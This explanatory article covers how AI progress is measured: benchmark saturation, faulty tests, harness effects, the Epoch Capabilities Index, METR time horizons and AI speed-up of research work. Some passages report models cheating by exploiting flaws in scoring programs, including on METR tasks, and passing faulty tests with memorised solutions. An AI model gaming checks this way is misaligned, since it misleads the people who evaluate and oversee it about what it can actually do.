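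Most of the progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 came within a few months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored below 10%. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June. The launch score isn't strictly comparable with these scores, because Epoch AI later issued a second version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

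A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In Buntz's comparison, the leading models scored between 87% and 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2 ranged from 31% to 54%, so that benchmark was much more useful for telling them apart at the time.

Saturation also means no single benchmark can show a long-term trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a newsletter post from May 2025, argued that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027 because tests hard enough to challenge them didn't exist yet. It also warned against reading too much into any one test. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

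### Faulty tasks, harnesses and budgets

Some benchmark tasks are broken. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard measure of coding ability, gives models real problems from open-source software and runs tests on their solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

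The audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. A programmer who solved everything correctly, but not always in the way the tests required, might have scored about 84%. In Buntz's table from two months earlier, the leading models scored 76% to 81%, so much of the apparent room for improvement was probably error in the test. A score well above 84% wouldn't necessarily show greater programming skill, because a model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the solution the test was written for.

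Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness gives the model the task, supplies any tools, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched in September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it. The model got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Changing the harness raised the score by 6.4 in log-odds, compared with 5.8 for the rise from the launch score of 0.5% to 62.7%. This comparison is rough because small changes in a score near 100% produce large changes in log-odds, but the harness clearly had a large effect.

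The standard score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals or with earlier models. The higher score may be a better guide to how well the model can perform in OpenAI's own products. A trend line that starts at 0.5% in March and ends at 99.9% in September combines the effects of a better model and a better harness.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Claude Fable 5's safety filters block some requests, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators can either count a blocked task as a failure or hand it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a handover on about 8% of the tasks in its index, so Fable 5's published score is partly based on Opus 4.8's answers.

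In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. If that is right, the twentyfold difference in cost matters much more than the difference in score. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks, according to IBTimes UK. The leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

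Developers can often pay for a higher score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running Fable 5 on the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $9,940, compared with $4,970 for Opus 4.8, and produced a score 5.7% higher. A record score therefore can't settle a forecast with a cost limit, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI, unless the evaluator also publishes what the score cost.

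### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around saturation by combining easy and hard benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

score = σ( *α* × (*C* − *D*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

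The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns log-odds into a percentage. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then lets the model solve many more of them. It is shallow if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

A small invented example can be solved by hand. Models A and B have both taken an easy benchmark and a hard one.

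| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 5% |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |

1. Fix the scale. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Doubling all the gaps and halving all the slopes would change nothing either. Ho and colleagues deal with this by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Here the easy benchmark gets those values.
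2. Find the abilities. With *D* = 0 and *α* = 1, a model's ability is just its log-odds on the easy benchmark. The log-odds of 73% are about 1 and those of 88% are about 2, so A has an ability of 1 and B has an ability of 2.
3. Find the hard benchmark's slope. The log-odds are about −3 for A and −1 for B. One extra unit of ability raised them by 2, so the slope is 2.
4. Find its difficulty. For B, −1 = 2 × (2 − *D*), which gives *D* = 2.5.

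Now suppose model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%. Its log-odds are 1, so 1 = 2 × (*C* − 2.5) and its ability is 3. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy benchmark. Neighbouring models are one unit of ability apart, but their scores on the hard benchmark differ by 22 and 46 percentage points.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit has about 250 unknowns, far fewer than the number of scores, so no solution matches every score exactly. They chose the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. One unit of ability in the original fit equals about 24 index points.

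The predictions are fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, they account on average for 71% of the variation between models. But the index isn't precise enough to reliably rank models with close scores. In Epoch AI's table from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record of 161.7 with a score of 162.5. The 90% interval around each score is about six points wide, so nobody can be confident that Fable 5 was the better model.

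The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding new information. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably too high, because hardly any model has done well enough on them to show the capability level at which scores rise.

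A single overall score can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The software score is probably the better starting point for forecasting the Automated Coder.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

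Several analyses suggest that AI began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the abilities of the models that were the most capable when released. The best fit put the bend in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.35 units a year (roughly 8 index points) before then and by 0.69 units a year (roughly 16 points) afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast.

This is weak evidence by itself. When Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average. They had also decided to count only a doubling as a detection, and the real data fell just short of that.

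Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data available up to some point, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added the next AI model to the data and repeated the process. This makes it harder for a flexible curve to score well just because it fits every fluctuation in past data.

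Epoch AI did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. Reasoning models started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

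According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best reasoning models have gained 14 index points a year, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6. The trend line for reasoning models also started nearly five points above the line for non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

This looks more like a one-time speed-up than continuing acceleration. Progress among reasoning models followed a nearly straight line for two years, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was about one point above that line. But Epoch AI's April study found that several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so a gradual speed-up is still possible.

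The newest score leaves it unclear whether the pace has changed again. Globaia, a website that charts the index, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. The line from September, extended to mid-November, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the expected range. Part of the jump may come from the scale itself, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia's chart has GPT-4 at 122, while the September table had it at 126. Scores for a few more releases should settle the question.

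The exception is the WeirdML index, where a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have recently been training for. The data may also be too limited to tell, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

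If the first explanation is right, the speed-up comes partly from which skills companies chose to train. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Those subjects therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. The measures also largely describe the same models doing similar work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

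All these comparisons assume that a point at the bottom of the scale is worth as much as a point at the top. The formula makes each point the same change in log-odds on tests, but it can't show whether going from 125 to 130 made as much difference to an employer as going from 155 to 160.

### Work that is hard to grade, and models nobody outside can test

Benchmarks need tasks that can be graded, so they can't easily include much of what people do at work, such as judging which project to drop, persuading a colleague, or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing. If companies train models most heavily on tasks that computers can check, a capability index based on benchmarks will rise faster than the models' ability at everything else.

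Epoch AI has tried to test this on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. This is one small organisation's view of its own work, and a model could fall just short of that standard and still save people a lot of time. But the result shows that a model can have the highest ECI score and still not be good enough for an office job.

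Public indices also miss models that companies don't release. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, and outsiders can't produce scores for a model they can't run. For example, independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because it was not publicly available.

METR's November study used a version of the index that Anthropic computes for its own models. According to Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic is for an internal system called Model 4, while the newly released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are variants of Model 3. He considers Models 3 and 4 reasonably close in ability, but METR also tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

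The longer companies hold their models back, the further public scores lag behind the models they use internally. If a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, and the frontier advances by 14 points a year, the public index is nearly five points behind what the company already has. A forecast of when a company will first have an Automated Coder in-house would then be four months too late if it were based on public scores.

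## What does the length of tasks AI can finish tell us?

METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks models, but a score of 160 doesn't correspond to any piece of work a model could do.

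A two-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour the AI can replace, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on misreadings of its work. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours, as people often think. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

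### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most came from two existing collections. HCAST covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench consists of eight-hour research engineering problems. Kwa and colleagues wrote another 66 tasks that take people less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

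In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 157 of these are from HCAST, five are from RE-Bench and 66 are the very short ones. The method has four steps:

1. Time skilled people. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
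2. Run the model. METR gives it tools for running code and has it attempt each task about six times. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure, and people review any attempt that looks like cheating.
3. Fit a curve for the model's chance of success against the logarithm of human time.
4. Find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is

*p* = σ( *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) )

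where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. The formula is similar to the one for the Epoch index, but Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses human time as the difficulty.

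Suppose an invented model gets these results:

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 82% | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 62% | 0.5 |
| 4 hours | 38% | −0.5 |
| 16 hours | 18% | −1.5 |

Each row's tasks are four times as long as the previous row's, which is two doublings, and the log-odds fall by 1. The slope *β* is therefore 0.5 per doubling. The log-odds reach zero halfway between one hour and four hours on a logarithmic scale, so the 50% horizon is two hours. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so task length must be halved 1.39 / 0.5 = 2.8 times from two hours, which gives an 80% horizon of about 18 minutes.

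Real results don't fit a curve exactly, so METR uses logistic regression to find the values of *h* and *β* that fit best. METR also gives less weight to each task from a large group of similar tasks.

### From minutes to hours

The first five rows below come from METR's January table. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the Claude Mythos Preview figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

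| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
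| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that it had fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The first five rows of the table predate the fix. Metavert puts Claude Opus 4.5's corrected horizon at about 4.9 hours.

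The last row probably understates what Mythos Preview can do, because METR tested an early version. Alexander Barry, who has analysed time horizons for METR, wrote that that version seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. METR's January release has newer figures, which run up to Claude Opus 4.5:

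| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the newer figure in the first row uses old estimates for them. Anyone quoting a doubling time should say which period it covers, because the rates in the last column differ so much. The March correction matters much less than the choice of period. Cutting the newest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, out of roughly six since early 2024, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by about five days.

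METR updated the plot again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

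### Why is the 80% horizon so much shorter?

According to Metavert, Claude Opus 4.5 has a corrected 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. By the formula, the 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/*β*) times the 80% horizon. Here it is six times as long, so *β* is about 0.54 per doubling of task length. If success fell twice as steeply with task length, the 50% horizon would be only about 2.4 times the 80% horizon.

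Success could fall gradually because long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple version, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate would halve each time the task got longer by a fixed amount, and its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would put the 80% horizon at about 95 minutes, nearly twice the actual figure.

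Differences between tasks probably explain much of the rest. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Because the model consistently fails some tasks of this length, tasks have to be much shorter before it can do 80% of them.

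Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 26 AIs, an AI got the same result on every attempt at a task 83% of the time. That figure would be about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw at the success rate that a curve like METR's predicts for the task's length.

This limits how much a user gains by trying again. If each try were a coin flip, three tries would give an 88% chance of at least one success. GPT-5 would never get much above two thirds on those tasks, however many tries it had.

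Critics object that 50% is a low bar, since few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. METR replies that the threshold makes little difference to the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If the 50% horizon stays six times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon will reach any given length 2.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is about eight months at the fastest rate in the table and 17 months at the slowest.

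That reply is good enough for anyone who can accept one failure in five, but not for work where one mistake in a hundred is too many. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, but hasn't been able to check.

### Why METR ran out of tasks

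METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the model usually completes some tasks and usually fails others. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Metavert reports that just five take 16 hours or more. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the results do little to limit how high its horizon could be, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

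METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Measuring more takes a lot of time, because four people attempting a 16-hour task can spend 64 hours on it between them, and more than half of attempts at the longer tasks often fail. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half for the people they had hired. They consider this artificially low because their pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. Their task lengths come only from the people who succeeded, which probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are and so understates the abilities of the best models.

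Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. For example, a model might find a flaw in the scoring program and get full marks without doing the task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the slope from the invented example, the model's 50% horizon would be 4.6, 12 and 26 hours respectively.

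METR had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It got three incompatible time horizons, depending on how it scored cheating, and didn't consider the results robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone deciding what work to give the model. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human experts achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate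 of human costs is very uncertain, and the results come from only one project.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

A task can take a person a long time because it is hard, or because there is a lot to read or type. Kwa and colleagues did find that models' average success rate fell fairly steadily as human time increased. But when Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between time and difficulty to be a curve rather than a straight line, they found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, on average. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

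Part of the reason may be that people spend much of a short task getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The flat stretch mostly affects estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. The plot is probably a good record of how much models have improved at these tasks, even if the minutes and hours on its axis are misleading. But difficulty might level off or rise sharply again among longer tasks, and the current set has too few of them to tell.

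How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a few issues from one of METR's software projects to contractors and to the people who maintained the code. The contractors took five to 18 times longer. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. Three models failed it in about 30 attempts. Overall, the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did.

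METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to about 30 to 90 minutes of work for someone who knows the project well. This estimate is rough because only four of the issues had times for both groups.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers to estimate how long tasks take humans. Most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, so they may well be faster than average programmers. They also knew less about each task than an employee would, which would make them slower. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge both effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

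These errors matter most if they affect short and long tasks differently. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems described earlier, using its creators' estimates of how long the problems would take. The horizon appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the estimates were far too low for the easiest problems. Four problems estimated at less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. METR also estimated the times for most of its longest tasks, so errors in those estimates could similarly distort the most recent part of its trend.

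### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program to check the result. The AI works without colleagues and rarely has to deal with limited resources, and little changes while it is working. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible or the situation is new. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

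For tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered success rates by about eight percentage points. But models improved just as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is METR's best reply to the objection, because it suggests that models reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve at the same pace. However, the "messier" tasks were still much tidier than most research.

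Later evidence has been less reassuring. In March 2026, METR reported that even when recent AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified passed the automatic tests, project maintainers would still refuse to merge about half of them. In the November update, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this to the difficulty of using reinforcement learning when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

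In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If this slower growth continued, it would contradict METR's finding that AI improves at the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. But four months is a short period, and what employees ask AI to do can change as the models improve.

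### How reliable is the recent slope?

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours all year, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Those tasks' topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a co-author of METR's paper said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are costly.

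Another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though Sonnet was obviously better. The overlap matters less than it seems, because if METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon goes up together. The difference between two models is therefore more certain than either horizon. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon.

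That defence works best over several years, because over shorter periods the choice of tasks can change the slope as well. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, that of an older GPT-4 model fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It published an interval for the doubling time since 2023, from 107 to 161 days, but none for the period since 2024.

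The newest models' results are the hardest to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. Timothy B. Lee notes that this could be a real acceleration or a statistical artefact, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Errors in how fast the horizon grows matter much more to a forecaster than errors in its current length. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1 model, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

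## Is AI speeding up real work and its own development?

Benchmark scores and time horizons come from tasks researchers prepared for AI. Many forecasts also depend on whether AI helps people get more done and helps AI companies improve their models faster. If the companies do improve their models faster, a trend line drawn through past progress will give dates that are too late.

### Task speed, output and the pace of progress

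People use "speed-up" for three different quantities:

- task speed: how much faster someone finishes a particular piece of work with AI;
- uplift: the factor by which AI raises everything a person or team produces;
- pace of progress: how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period.

A large gain in task speed may produce little uplift, because the work AI doesn't help with still takes as long as before. If a team used to spend a share *s* of its time on work that AI now makes *k* times faster,

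uplift = 1 / ( (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* )

| Share of work AI speeds up | Uplift if AI makes it 12 times faster | Uplift if AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |

If AI helps with half the work, output can at most double, however good the AI gets. Checking the AI's work also takes time. If it takes a tenth of the team's original hours, the uplift in the second row falls from 1.8 to about 1.6.

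The pace of progress may rise even less than researchers' output. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and much of the improvement in AI has come from larger training runs, which happen whether or not researchers are more productive. At a hypothetical company, half of all progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. The algorithms improve in proportion to the square root of researchers' output, because the researchers share a fixed amount of computing power. A twelvefold gain on half the researchers' work raises their output to 1.8 times its previous level, which makes the algorithms improve 1.36 times as fast. The overall pace is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.36 = 1.18 times what it was, an increase of 18%.

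For this company's pace to double, its algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the research output. To reach that output, AI would have to make 97% of the work twelve times faster. The square root and the even split are guesses, and the uplift formula doesn't account for researchers' ability to switch to whatever AI helps with most. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives similar reasons why a large acceleration would be surprising, namely diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on growing computing power.

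### Trials and surveys of people using AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for years. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* (roughly, "Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the design. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. Most developers used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

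Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. The tools are now long out of date, so the slowdown no longer matters much to a forecast. But the developers' misjudgment still matters, because many later estimates of how much AI speeds up work rely on people judging their own speed.

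METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. The last column below converts METR's (2026) estimates of task time into speed.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

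Both intervals in the follow-up include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by late 2025, but that the trial couldn't measure by how much. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

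Developers could also keep particular tasks out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back the five that AI would speed up, the trial will show no speed-up. This kind of selection gets worse as AI improves, because the people and tasks that gain most are the most likely to be missing.

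Employers care more about the value of work than its speed. An analyst who uses AI to make five charts in the time one used to take is five times faster, but the employer may not need the other four. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers how much AI tools had increased the value of what they produced as of about March 2026. The median answer among 349 people was between 1.4 and 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research* page, though METR says there are reasons to doubt the gain is that large.

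### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Alphabet said AI wrote half of new code at Google in 2026. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged (added to its production software), according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

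The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much it raises productivity. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, AI writes 80% of the code, but the gain depends on how useful those 400 lines are.

The total amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

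1. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and reading results.
2. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding only frees up half their time. They could do twice as much of everything else, and would have a use for only twice as much code.
3. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much. If the extra code is useful, it must be able to stand in for some of the other work, for example by letting researchers run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.
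4. A standard way to model this is to make output the square root of code times other work. The best split of time stays half and half, so code rises eightfold, other work stays the same, and output rises by √8, or 2.8 times.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. AI-written code may be wordier, or do jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. If each line is worth half as much, the gain in step 4 falls to √4, or two. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

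Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these estimates, and the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones that limit progress.

The largest productivity estimates come from asking staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model in the autumn said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), however, gives 12 as the upper end of the answers, not the average.

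METR considers these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. A gain for one person also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The 2025 trial is another reason for doubt, since developers got even the direction of the effect wrong immediately after doing the tasks.

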